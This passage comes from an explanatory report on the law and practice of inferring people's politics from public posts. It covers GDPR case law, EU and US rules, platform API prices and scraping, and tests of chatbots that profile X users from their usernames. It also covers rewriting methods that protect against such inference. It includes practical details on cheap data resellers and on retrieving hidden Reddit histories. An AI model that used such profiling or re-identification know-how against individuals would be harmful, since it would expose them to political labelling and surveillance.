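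EU DisinfoLab defended releasing the files by arguing that the tweets were already public, that Twitter's terms mentioned reuse for research, and that users had chosen their own pseudonyms. The Autorité de protection des données agreed that defending a study against its critics was a legitimate aim, but found that EU DisinfoLab could have achieved it with less harm by disguising the usernames, deleting the self-descriptions and giving access only to researchers or accredited journalists. It also found that users could not have foreseen being labelled pro-Russian, particularly those who had never declared a political affiliation.

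The pseudonyms didn't help because data remain personal as long as someone could reasonably work out whom they concern. EU DisinfoLab had to show that it had dealt with this risk, but it had not even assessed it. Showing this would be harder today because an AI agent can sometimes find the name behind an account for a few dollars.

The journalism exemption failed here because it requires weighing the public interest against the privacy of each person named, which nobody could have done for thousands of people in a few days. For research, the authority cited a Belgian law that came into force after the leak. It lets researchers distribute pseudonymised data, except for sensitive data such as political classifications. On that reading, a Belgian team probably could not have published anything like the Bluesky dataset by Rostami and colleagues, even with the user identifiers replaced.

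The authority reached its decision three and a half years after the leak, when copies of the files were still circulating online. The decision mainly benefited the people in the files by giving them an official document they could point to if anyone brought up the label.

### What the GDPR requires of someone who infers politics

Suppose a polling company in Paris uses a language model to infer which party a Reddit user supports from her comments. Her comments are personal data if the company or someone else could reasonably identify her. Using the model this way is also profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their interests or behaviour. An employee who read the comments and typed the party into a database would not be profiling her, but the company would still be processing her data.

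The company then needs a legal basis. If it doesn't have her consent, it will probably claim a "legitimate interest", which means showing that its purpose is legitimate, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that her interests don't outweigh its own. EU DisinfoLab failed this test when it released the files.

Because the company is inferring a political opinion, it must also comply with Article 9, which bans the processing of special category data unless an exception applies. These data include any that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. The Belgian authority explained that the rule is strict because a file of people's politics can expose them to discrimination, and someone with bad intentions could use it on a large scale.

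Three exceptions matter most here. The first is explicit consent, which the woman would have to give for this particular purpose, so accepting Reddit's terms of use would not be enough. The second covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The third covers research, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as pseudonymisation, so what researchers may do varies between countries.

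An exception lifts only the Article 9 ban. The company would still need its legal basis, and would normally have to tell the woman what it was doing. She could ask for a copy of the label, have it corrected if it was wrong, and object to the profiling. Few people would think to do this, because hardly anyone knows which companies have analysed their old comments.

The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, so a man who asks a chatbot about his neighbour's politics out of curiosity probably doesn't break it unless he posts the answer online.

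### Facts that somebody has to deduce

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled in 2022 that Article 9 isn't limited to explicit statements, so it can also cover inferred opinions. The case, known as *OT*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The declarations included the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce from it whether someone is gay.

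The Court held that publishing such names counted as processing special category data. The GDPR is meant to give sensitive facts strong protection, and that protection would be ineffective if it didn't cover data from which people can deduce those facts. The Court also noted that combining several items makes the intrusion worse, because together they give a detailed picture of someone's private life.

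The Court's formal answer in *OT* mentions only sexual orientation, although the question also covered political opinions. The reasoning applies at least as well to political opinions, because Article 9 refers to data "revealing" them but data "concerning" sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "revealing" naturally includes facts that someone has to deduce, and needed further arguments to read "concerning" the same way.

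A year later, in *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU considered how Meta tracked Facebook users on other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. It held that Meta was processing special category data if the visits could reveal information in a protected category. Visits to a political party's website would be an obvious example. The Court added that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. A socialist whom a model mislabels as a conservative therefore has the same protection as someone it labels correctly.

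The usual objection is that this makes nearly everything sensitive. Mondaq's *Time to rethink your sensitive data processing* points out that someone could deduce something sensitive from almost any information, and that regulators had already disagreed over whether merely using a dating app reveals a person's sexuality. Language models make the problem worse because, if the test is what somebody could deduce, more data become sensitive whenever the models improve. Even an archive of comments about cars might now count as sensitive.

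It is unclear how reliable a deduction must be before the data behind it count as sensitive, and courts will probably have to decide. Deducing a man's sexual orientation from his husband's name takes one fairly safe step, but deducing someone's political party from a comment about a truck takes a statistical guess that is often wrong. This uncertainty matters most to those who only store posts. A company that writes "Socialist" next to someone's name can hardly rely on it, because the label itself is information about a political opinion.

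Someone who discovers such a label may still not be compensated. The Austrian postal service had used demographic data to estimate which parties people were likely to favour, and a man sued because he was upset at the party it had assigned to him. In 2023 the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to prove that the breach had harmed him, although the harm didn't have to be serious.

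### Does a post about music make its author's politics public?

Suppose a woman has written 20 public comments about Taylor Swift, and a model concludes from them that she votes for the left. She has clearly made her taste in music public. The Article 9 ban doesn't apply if she has also "manifestly made public" her politics, but the CJEU does not appear to have decided whether ordinary posts like hers do that.

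A profiler could use *OT* to argue that if a person's comments are sensitive data because they reveal her politics, she made that sensitive data public herself by posting them. If that argument succeeded, the exception for data people have made public would apply to every public comment the ban covers, and Article 9 would give almost no protection to anyone who posts in public.

It is hard to argue that a person has "manifestly" made public an opinion that a model infers from their posts. In the CJEU's Meta ruling, clicking a "Like" button makes the resulting data manifestly public only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, knowing all the facts, to show the data to an unlimited number of people. That part of the ruling concerned who could see the data, and a comment on an open forum would probably pass the test. But it also shows that the Court expects a deliberate choice, and people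 can't deliberately publish a conclusion if they don't know that a model will draw it.

A 2024 CJEU ruling supports this view. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the court held that this did not entitle Meta to collect and analyse other data about his orientation to show him personalised adverts. If even an open statement doesn't entitle a company to use related data, a comment about an album is unlikely to.

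The Belgian authority drew a similar distinction. It thought that only people who displayed their political affiliation on Twitter could expect others to discuss it. This is indirect support, because the authority was weighing reasonable expectations rather than applying the exception.

A post about music therefore probably does not make its author's politics public, whereas a profile that reads "proud socialist" does. Posts that support strikes or higher taxes without naming a party fall between these cases. One workable test would be whether an ordinary reader would recognise the opinion in a single post without help from software. Under that test, an opinion that can be inferred only by combining many posts would never count as manifestly public.

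The distinction would be awkward to apply to a language model. A model that reads an entire history may base its answer on one open declaration, on dozens of remarks about music, or on both. A company that wanted to rely on the exception would need to know which posts led to each label, and the model's explanation of its answer may not be accurate.

### Limits on political advertising

Two newer EU laws deal with a common use of such labels, targeting adverts. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special category data. The ban covers commercial as well as political adverts, and it applies even if users consent.

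The regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, goes further. An advertiser may use personal data to target an online political advert only if three conditions hold:

1. The data came from the person directly.
2. The person explicitly agreed to their use for political advertising.
3. The targeting involves no profiling with special category data.

A campaign that inferred which parties people supported from their Reddit comments and targeted those people with adverts would fail all three. It could still ask supporters for their postcodes and, with their explicit consent, show them adverts about a local hospital. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU in 2025 and blamed the regulation.

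These laws leave gaps. The DSA's ban concerns adverts on platforms, so it doesn't cover a party that uses inferred opinions to decide which doors to knock on, or an employer who uses them to screen job applicants. It is also unclear whether either law would cover a covert experiment like the one on r/changemyview, because its personalised comments were not adverts in the usual sense. The GDPR applies to all of these uses, but enforcing it can take years.

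### What the AI Act leaves out

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer an individual's political opinions, race, religion or sexual orientation, but only when they use biometric data to do so. Biometric data are measurements of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as the shape of a face. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a system that guesses social media users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages.

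This ban does not cover a system that makes the same guess from the photographs' captions, because what people write about is not biometric data. This is odd, since the experiments on text show that a model can infer political alignment fairly well. Writing style is a less certain case. Typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, and a lawyer might argue that habits of phrasing are too, but most inferences about politics rely on the content of posts.

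The AI Act's separate ban on "social scoring" can apply to text. It covers systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or inferred characteristics, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. A landlord who used software to score applicants by the politics of their old comments might fall under it. A company that only compiled and sold political labels would have a better defence. The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight but does not ban them.

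The European Parliament approved changes to the AI Act in June 2026. According to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes simplify compliance while keeping the law's main provisions. They also ban "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of people.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' costs by amending the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. A leaked early draft would have removed Article 9's protection of inferred opinions by limiting the article to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. This would have reversed the effect of *OT* and allowed a company to analyse posts about music for political clues without relying on an exception.

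The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal, which would instead add a new exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system's training data or operation despite efforts to keep them out. The exception would help a developer whose training data happen to include political posts, but it wouldn't obviously help someone who sets out to infer people's politics, since they are not trying to avoid such data.

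The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. This proposal was separate from the definition of sensitive data, but it could have affected pseudonymous accounts just as much. A company that profiled Reddit usernames could have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it, though that argument would have weakened as re-identification became easier.

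EU governments rejected this part when they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the governments would keep the current definition of personal data and clarify what counts as pseudonymisation. Rudl argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that their position still weakens data protection and opens personal data to AI training.

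The package is not yet law, and the governments still have to negotiate it with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions. On 19 November, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) carried rights groups' appeal to EU lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. Until the two sides agree, the current wording of Article 9 and the CJEU's broad reading of it remain in force. The final text could still change either definition.

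### Privacy laws in US states

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but many states have passed their own. California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or behaviour. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that a business must disclose its inferences about a person if that person asks, even if it drew them from public information.

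California gives stronger protection to "sensitive" information, which includes religious beliefs, union membership and immigration status but not political opinions. Virginia and Colorado also leave out political opinions, though they protect religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Colorado's rules treat sensitive inferences as a separate category, so a company there would generally need consent to infer from someone's posts that she is Catholic, but not that she is a Republican.

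One likely reason is that party affiliation is less private in the United States. Many states record voters' party registration and make the records available to campaigns, and sometimes to the public. But unlike an inferred opinion, a party registration is something the voter chose to declare.

US state privacy laws tend to exclude publicly available information, which can include whatever a person has posted for anyone to read. In Europe, a public post is still personal data, and anyone who wants to use it has to justify that use. A company in California can usually collect the same post freely, and the person who wrote it may gain rights only over the profile built from it.

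Neither the US state laws nor the GDPR offers much protection against the monitoring by US immigration authorities. The state laws mainly regulate businesses and don't bind federal agencies such as ICE. The GDPR can apply to organisations abroad that monitor people in the EU, but a European regulator has no practical way to make a US agency delete a file.

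## Platform limits on access to posts

Until early 2023, researchers and developers could collect posts in bulk from Twitter and Reddit at little or no cost through each site's API, the official way for software to request a platform's data. Both companies now charge for access or require approval. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had restricted its API years earlier, largely because of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Bluesky still lets anyone read almost everything. These limits make large-scale profiling expensive but hardly hinder someone who wants to profile one person.

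### Prices and rules on four platforms

This was roughly the position in late 2026:

| Platform | Cost of reading posts | Main restrictions | Route for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $0.005 per post | No scraping without permission, no inferring politics | Pay the normal price or apply under EU law |
| Reddit | Free for approved non-commercial use | No identifying people, no government surveillance | Apply to Reddit or under EU law |
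| Meta | No open API for strangers' posts | No automated collection without permission | Apply to Meta or under EU law |
| Bluesky | Free | Few | None needed |

When Twitter ended free access in early 2023, it offered a plan at $5,000 a month, which was too expensive for most academics, according to Michigan Public (2023). A smaller plan later cost $200 a month (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In February 2026 the company, by then called X, switched to charging for each item. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that only apps serving the public good still get free access.

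X lists a price of half a cent per post, so 100 posts by one person cost 50 cents. Lee and colleagues collected no more than 100 posts from each Reddit user. But the 18.4 million items that Rostami and colleagues downloaded from Bluesky would cost $92,000 on X. X also limits how many posts a customer can read each month. The limit was 2 million in mid-2026, according to X's *How billing works*, and is now 3 million, according to Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data. Even at 3 million a month, collecting 18.4 million posts would take more than six months. Anyone who needs to read more than the monthly limit has to negotiate an enterprise contract.

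X also restricts what API users may do with the posts. X's *Restricted use cases* prohibits inferring or storing a user's political beliefs, with no exception for research. API users may analyse posts in aggregate if they store no usernames or other personal data. A research team could therefore count how many posts support a candidate, but labelling each author's stance, as several of the Twitter experiments did, would break the rule.

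The same page bans background checks, surveillance and individual profiling. API users normally need a person's consent to link an X account to a real identity. Without consent, they may still make this link using public posts and profiles if the person would reasonably expect it.

Reddit began charging heavy-usage apps for access on 1 July 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, but promised to keep access free for academics. In 2024 it published a policy on public posts. According to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*, the policy forbids Reddit's partners from using posts to identify people, check their backgrounds or help governments monitor them.

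Reddit tightened access again in November 2025. According to Postpone, which makes software for scheduling Reddit posts, developers can no longer create their own access keys, and every app needs Reddit's approval. GummySearch (2025), a commercial tool for researching Reddit discussions, closed on 30 November because Reddit's API policies forbid commercial applications.

The programme that Reddit had promised researchers had still not appeared in October 2025, according to a conference talk by Ari Stillman reported in Snurb's *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (2025). However, NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian research group, found in its assessment, *Reddit*, that researchers could collect posts through the API once Reddit had approved their account.

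Meta's ordinary API mainly serves apps whose users have agreed to share their own data. Researchers used to follow public posts with CrowdTangle, a tool Meta closed in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to academic and non-profit researchers who apply. When it launched in 2023, it covered personal accounts only if they were verified or had a large following, so it was of little use for studying ordinary people's posting histories.

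Bluesky, by contrast, publishes a continuous stream of everything its users post so that other companies can build apps on the same network. Anyone can read the stream without payment or approval. In 2025 Bluesky proposed a setting that would let users state whether they accept uses such as AI training, but it would not prevent anyone from copying their posts.

### Disputes over scraping

Scraping means using software to copy web pages instead of requesting data through the API. Since September 2023, X has banned all scraping without its written consent. Its earlier terms allowed crawling within limits, as TechRadar's *Twitter's Terms of Service now bans AI data scraping* explains.

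Since November 2024, X's terms have required anyone who breaks them by accessing more than a million posts in 24 hours to pay $15,000 per million posts. That is 1.5 cents per post, three times the current API price. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same clause in the version dated January 2026. The clause doesn't apply to someone who copies a few thousand posts by one user.

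The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, thinks X added the clause in response to losing a lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that scraped public posts for its research. A federal court dismissed the case because the only damages X could point to came from what the group had published. With a fixed sum in the contract, X may not need to prove how much scraping has cost it. The Knight Institute expects the clause to stifle independent research.

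Other platforms have gone to court. In January 2024 a US judge ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 and the AI search company Perplexity that October, accusing both of using its users' posts without a licence.

The lawsuits and bans have not ended the trade in posts. A price guide from Xpoz, which has an interest in making X look expensive, lists X posts from unofficial sellers at as little as $0.05 per thousand, compared with $5 from X. A seller charging $0.05 would lose $4.95 per thousand if it paid X's list price.

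### Access under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms, those with monthly users equal to at least 10% of the EU's population. X, Facebook and Instagram have been designated as very large platforms since 2023. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Platforms have four months to comply, so Reddit's duties begin around the end of the year. Bluesky is too small to qualify.

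Researchers who want public posts apply directly to the platform, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure, but they don't have to work at a university.

Researchers who want data that isn't public, such as how many people saw a post, need a national regulator to vet them first. They must belong to a research organisation and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision and sends the request to the platform. This route opened in October 2025.

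On either route, the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that researchers must show they need the data and may use them only for that research. A campaign looking for likely voters would not qualify, but a team measuring how much public posts reveal about people's politics could probably argue that it was studying a risk to privacy. The team would still have to comply with the GDPR.

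Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, will decide most applications for non-public data because most of the very large platforms have their EU base there. It surveyed 116 researchers in 2025 about their plans and the obstacles they expected. The law firm Matheson describes high interest in this new route. But when Matheson wrote its briefing, after the regulator issued guidance in February 2026, the regulator had not yet ordered any platform to provide data and had reportedly rejected one application. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting at which the Commission and national regulators prepared platforms for the first requests. It is too early to tell whether the route works.

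The Commission has done more to enforce access to public posts. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which was obstructing researchers, partly through its ban on scraping. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Elon Musk is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has said it will support him in the case, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

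The Commission also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta had made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covered the latest step against Meta on 3 December, which concerns a different duty.

American researchers have no comparable right. In a letter to Reddit, US congresswoman Zoe Lofgren (2024) urged platforms to give them access too, and argued that such access had proved workable without harming privacy.

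### Looking people up with a chatbot

Someone using a chatbot that can browse the web may not need the API. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models only X usernames and asking for each person's age, gender, social class and politics.

In the first of two tests, the researchers invented 48 people, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, two political sides and three social classes. GPT-4o wrote 30 tweets for each person. Some were openly political, but many were about subjects like pancakes or homework. Over 15 days, research assistants posted the tweets on new private accounts. They then made the accounts public for 24 hours and queried the models. X suspended 21 of the accounts, which left 27 for the main analysis.

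The second test was the one with 1,384 survey participants, who had shared their usernames and described their own politics in 2018.

GPT-4o, o3 and a small browsing version of Meta's Llama 3 never refused to look anyone up. A model from Mistral also gave answers, but most were wrong. When the researchers asked it to explain one, it replied that it couldn't access individual Twitter accounts.

The researchers tried six ways of asking and based their main results on one of them. This table shows how often the models were right about politics with that version, and the range across all six:

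| Test | GPT-4o | o3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented accounts (liberal or conservative) | 48% (41–62%) | 52% (38–62%) | 52% (48–52%) |
| Survey participants (liberal, moderate or conservative) | 59% (34–59%) | 42% (22–42%) | not tested |

None of the models did better than chance on the invented accounts. Llama did not identify a single conservative, so it was probably answering "liberal" every time. Alizadeh and colleagues consider these results a lower bound, because the accounts were new and had few posts. The models may also have seen few or none of the tweets, because the accounts were public for only 24 hours, and in the team's pilot tests new posts took 24 to 48 hours to become available to most models.

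GPT-4o's 59% on the survey participants was the best of its six results. It fell to 34%, about what random guessing would achieve, when the researchers replaced the username with a link to the same profile. Even 59% may not be impressive, because the "moderate" group was so broad that always answering "moderate" might have worked as well. The survey answers were also seven years old, so some people had probably changed their minds.

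GPT-4o did worse on conservatives in both the survey test and the test on invented accounts. On the invented accounts, o3 did worse on liberals, but there were too few of these accounts for either model's difference on them to mean much. Neither model showed a significant difference between men and women when inferring politics in the survey test.

The experiment is better evidence about access than about political inference. The models could draw on posts, replies and profile pictures without the researchers paying X for any of them. GPT-4o produced a dated list when asked for Elon Musk's tweets from November 2024. But Musk's tweets appear all over the web, so this doesn't show that a model could retrieve the full history of someone with 80 followers. Current models may be able to find more than these did.

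### Hiding and deleting posts

In June 2025, Reddit began letting users hide their posts and comments from their profile. Some research describes Reddit histories as impossible to hide, which was accurate before then. heise online's *Reddit users can now hide posts and comments in their profile* explains that people can hide everything or only what they wrote in particular forums, but can't hide individual posts. Profiles still show everything unless the user changes the setting.

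Hiding a posting history makes a person's posts harder to collect, because a stranger can no longer read ten years of comments on one page. The software in the University of Zurich experiment read each poster's last 100 posts and comments, which would have been harder to collect for users with hidden profiles.

The setting hides a user's history from casual readers, but the comments remain in the forums under the same username. Stuff (2025) reports that moderators can also see the whole history for 28 days after someone posts or comments in their forum or sends them a message. A determined reader can get around the setting with a free program, listed on Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, that fetches hidden Reddit posts from public archives and displays them on the user's profile.

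A private account on X or Instagram gives stronger protection, since only approved followers can see new posts. Those followers can still take screenshots, and making an account private doesn't delete copies that others made while it was public. Bluesky launched without private accounts, so people who wanted to keep their posts from strangers had to post elsewhere.

Deletion rules have the same weakness. X's *Privacy and control are essential* requires anyone who stores posts from its API to delete any that their authors delete or make private. They must do this as soon as reasonably possible, or within 24 hours if X or the author asks. But an author can't ask without knowing who has a copy. People who scraped the posts never agreed to the rule, and researchers who downloaded Reddit in bulk before 2023 have copies that users can't delete.

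Deleting a Reddit account removes the username from its comments but leaves the comments online. The live site then no longer links the comments to each other, which makes it much harder to infer the user's attitudes from them, but copies made before the deletion still have the username.

In 2024, Google was reportedly the only major search engine still showing new Reddit posts, because it had a paid deal with Reddit and the others could no longer crawl the site. In August 2025, Reddit also stopped the Internet Archive from copying anything except Reddit's home page, saying that AI companies had been taking posts from the archive. These restrictions reduce the number of new copies but don't affect existing ones.

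### Whom the limits stop

The platforms say the limits protect users, which is partly true. Reading 100 posts by each of a million voters would cost $500,000 at X's prices and far exceed the monthly cap. GummySearch's closure shows that Reddit's rules can shut down a business that wants to comply with them. Blocking researchers can protect people too, since a published dataset like the one from Bluesky exposes thousands of users to political labels they never agreed to.

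Critics reply that the limits mainly stop people who obey them. A university has a legal department and an ethics committee and publishes its methods, so X can easily tell if it has broken the rules. An anonymous scraper faces none of these checks and can buy the same posts for a hundredth of the price. X's rules also forbid surveillance by anyone, yet ICE's statement of work listed X among the platforms its contractor should monitor. Neither X nor ICE appears to have explained how the contractor can do this within the rules.

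The platforms also have a financial motive. Reddit said in 2023 that it "needs to be fairly paid" for its data, and it now earns money from access that others have lost. X forbids API users to infer people's politics, but it makes its own inferences from people's posts, and its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lists politics among the interests it infers. Being interested in politics is different from supporting a party, but the policy also lets X use sensitive information to make inferences where the law permits. X's master agreement lets enterprise customers license some inferred details, including age, gender and interests.

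Critics of the limits have the stronger argument when someone wants to profile one person. A colleague or employer needs only a few hundred posts, which cost a dollar or two through the API and can be copied by hand for free. The limits do more to prevent mass profiling, but only if platforms enforce them against paying customers and resellers as well as academics. Outsiders can't easily check whether platforms do this, partly because the same limits restrict the research needed to find out.

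## Rewriting posts so that they reveal less

Platform limits do little to stop someone from profiling one person, so people who want to keep posting in public but hide their views have to change what they post. Protective rewriting means rewording a post to reveal less about its author while keeping its meaning. Language models have become fairly good at hiding an author's city or job this way, but nobody appears to have tested whether they can hide an author's politics.

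### Why removing names is not enough

Standard tools such as Microsoft's Presidio find and mask names, places, dates and similar details in a text. They can miss signs of a person's attitudes, which rarely depend on such details. Someone who writes "death tax" instead of "estate tax" probably leans right. A post's topic, such as homeschooling, can give a similar hint, and so can a cultural reference, such as a joke borrowed from a political podcast.

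Masking also fails with ordinary personal facts. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a writer who was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. Deleting one of the two ages doesn't help, because the other still reveals the writer's current age.

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well masking personal details protects against inference in 675 legal and online documents. Even when software had masked more than 90% of the details, protection fell as low as 33%, because a model could recover most of the information from the context. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that masking tools can give their users a false sense of safety.

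### A loop of guessing and rewriting

Staab and his colleagues showed that GPT-4 infers personal attributes well, then used the same ability to protect writers' privacy. In their method, adversarial anonymization, one model reads a text, infers the author's traits and lists the clues it used. A second model rewrites the passages that contain those clues. The first model then reads only the new version, and the process repeats until that model can't infer any of the chosen traits or a set number of rounds is complete.

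Suppose that a nurse in Boston wants to hide her job and her city:

| Version | Text | Inferences and clues |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Came off a double on the med-surg floor, then sat in traffic for an hour because the Sumner is shut again. But the city has money for bike lanes nobody uses. | Nurse ("double", "med-surg floor"); Boston ("the Sumner", a road tunnel) |
| After round 1 | Came off a double at the hospital, then sat in traffic for an hour because the tunnel is shut again. But the city has money for bike lanes nobody uses. | Hospital worker ("double", "hospital"); perhaps a city on the water ("the tunnel") |
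| After round 2 | Finished a very long shift, then sat in traffic for an hour because of a road closure. But the city has money for bike lanes nobody uses. | Nothing certain about job or city |

Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 real Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each, with the same eight attributes as in their earlier work. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original texts and 66.3% after masking with a commercial tool from Microsoft. Three rounds of adversarial anonymization lowered its accuracy to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the texts five times without feedback naming the clues, inference accuracy stayed about ten points higher.

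The rewriting loop hid specific facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still identified the right country 46% of the time, but the right city only 1.3% of the time.

Fifty people then compared rewritten texts with the synthetic originals and rated how well the meaning survived on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewrites scored 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. The masking tool's output scored 0.47 and was much harder to read.

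The most expensive version cost less than $0.035 per comment per round. Du and colleagues found that very active Reddit users had an average of 857 comments. Rewriting a history of that length over five rounds would cost up to $150 with the most expensive version and less than $2 with a small open model.

### Rewriting on the user's own device

Using GPT-4 to remove private information from a post means sending that information to OpenAI. In *Look Twice before You Leap*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead ran the loop of finding clues and rewriting them on Llama 3 8B, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. The model kept finding clues that weren't there, and its unnecessary rewrites turned a lively story into a bland summary. The researchers preserved more of the meaning by having the model check each supposed clue before rewriting anything. The system needs only about 4 gigabytes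 of graphics memory.

Another solution is to train a small model to rewrite the posts. SEAL, the system in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025), is trained on recorded sessions of GPT-4o rewriting texts. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) starts with the same recordings, then trains the model further on its own rewrites. The model writes eight versions of each text, and a frozen copy of it scores them by how little it can infer about the writer and how much of the meaning remains.

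Both systems rely on SynthPAI, a dataset that Hanna Yukhymenko and colleagues released in 2024. Language models wrote its Reddit-style comments while playing invented people with assigned ages, jobs and other traits. Researchers can share such data without exposing anyone, but the histories are short. Each person has about 26 comments of 19 words each. The Reddit users that Du and colleagues studied had written roughly 70 times as much.

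Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested the systems on 723 SynthPAI comments. GLM-5, a large Chinese model, tried to infer the same eight attributes and also scored how much meaning remained:

| Method | Attributes inferred | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 100% |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 61.0% | 94% |
| Adversarial anonymization with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 76% |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 60% |
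| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 61% |
| SEAL, most private round | 24.4% | 47% |
| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 42% |

The small models hid more than Claude did, but they also changed the meaning more. This was partly by design, because GRASP's training gave privacy nine times the weight of text quality. At their best balance, GRASP and SEAL were almost equal on both measures in the table. GRASP's lead came mainly from inventing fewer details.

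GRASP costs about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o. Each round of guessing and rewriting takes about 14 seconds per comment, so five rounds take more than a minute. That is tolerable for a new post but slow for a history of several hundred comments.

### Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

None of these methods can promise that a cleverer observer will fail. Differential privacy can, in a limited sense. It adds randomness to the rewriting so that the result would have been possible, and not too much less likely, if the original had been different. One such method, DP-MLM, replaces each word with one drawn at random from a language model's suggestions. If $M$ is the random replacement, $w$ and $w'$ are any two original words, and $v$ is any possible output, the guarantee is

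$$\Pr[M(w)=v]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(w')=v]$$

When the privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, is zero, the output reveals nothing about the original word. The guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ grows. The guarantee holds against any future model because no later calculation on the output can undo it, as *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) notes.

However, the guarantee covers one word at a time, and the budgets for separate words add up. With a budget of $\varepsilon=10$ per word, a given replacement can be up to 22,000 times as likely for one original word as for another. The total budget is 1,000 for a 100-word comment and 100,000 for a history of 100 such comments, which guarantees practically nothing about the history. Keeping the total at 10 would leave each word a budget of 0.001, and the replacements would be almost random.

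Even the weaker guarantee makes texts hard to read. A sample output in *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) contains the phrase "didn't have to diocese in all basic needs which was pumped".

These budgets describe the worst case, and real observers may learn much less. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, compared several methods on 53 interviews published by Anthropic, all of which an AI agent had already linked to a particular person or small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees from rewritten transcripts. The researchers also measured how much useful content remained, by checking whether a model could still recover facts about the person together with what they had said:

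| Method | Interviews re-identified, by model | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite from a short instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Adversarial anonymization | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 2 to 7 | 76.1% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

At $\varepsilon=10$, DP-MLM protected everyone by destroying the content of their posts. At $\varepsilon=140$, it performed about as well as adversarial anonymization, but its formal privacy guarantee was almost meaningless.

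AURA, the researchers' own system, first searches the web for details that could identify the person, such as an unusual research topic, and then rewrites only the risky passages. The search seems to be why it protects privacy better. When AURA hid only the usual eight attributes and used the same model as adversarial anonymization, the observers identified about as many people with either method.

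The differences between methods are more reliable than the raw counts. The researchers chose interviews that an agent had already identified, so a second attempt might have missed some of them even without rewriting.

### Can rewriting hide political views?

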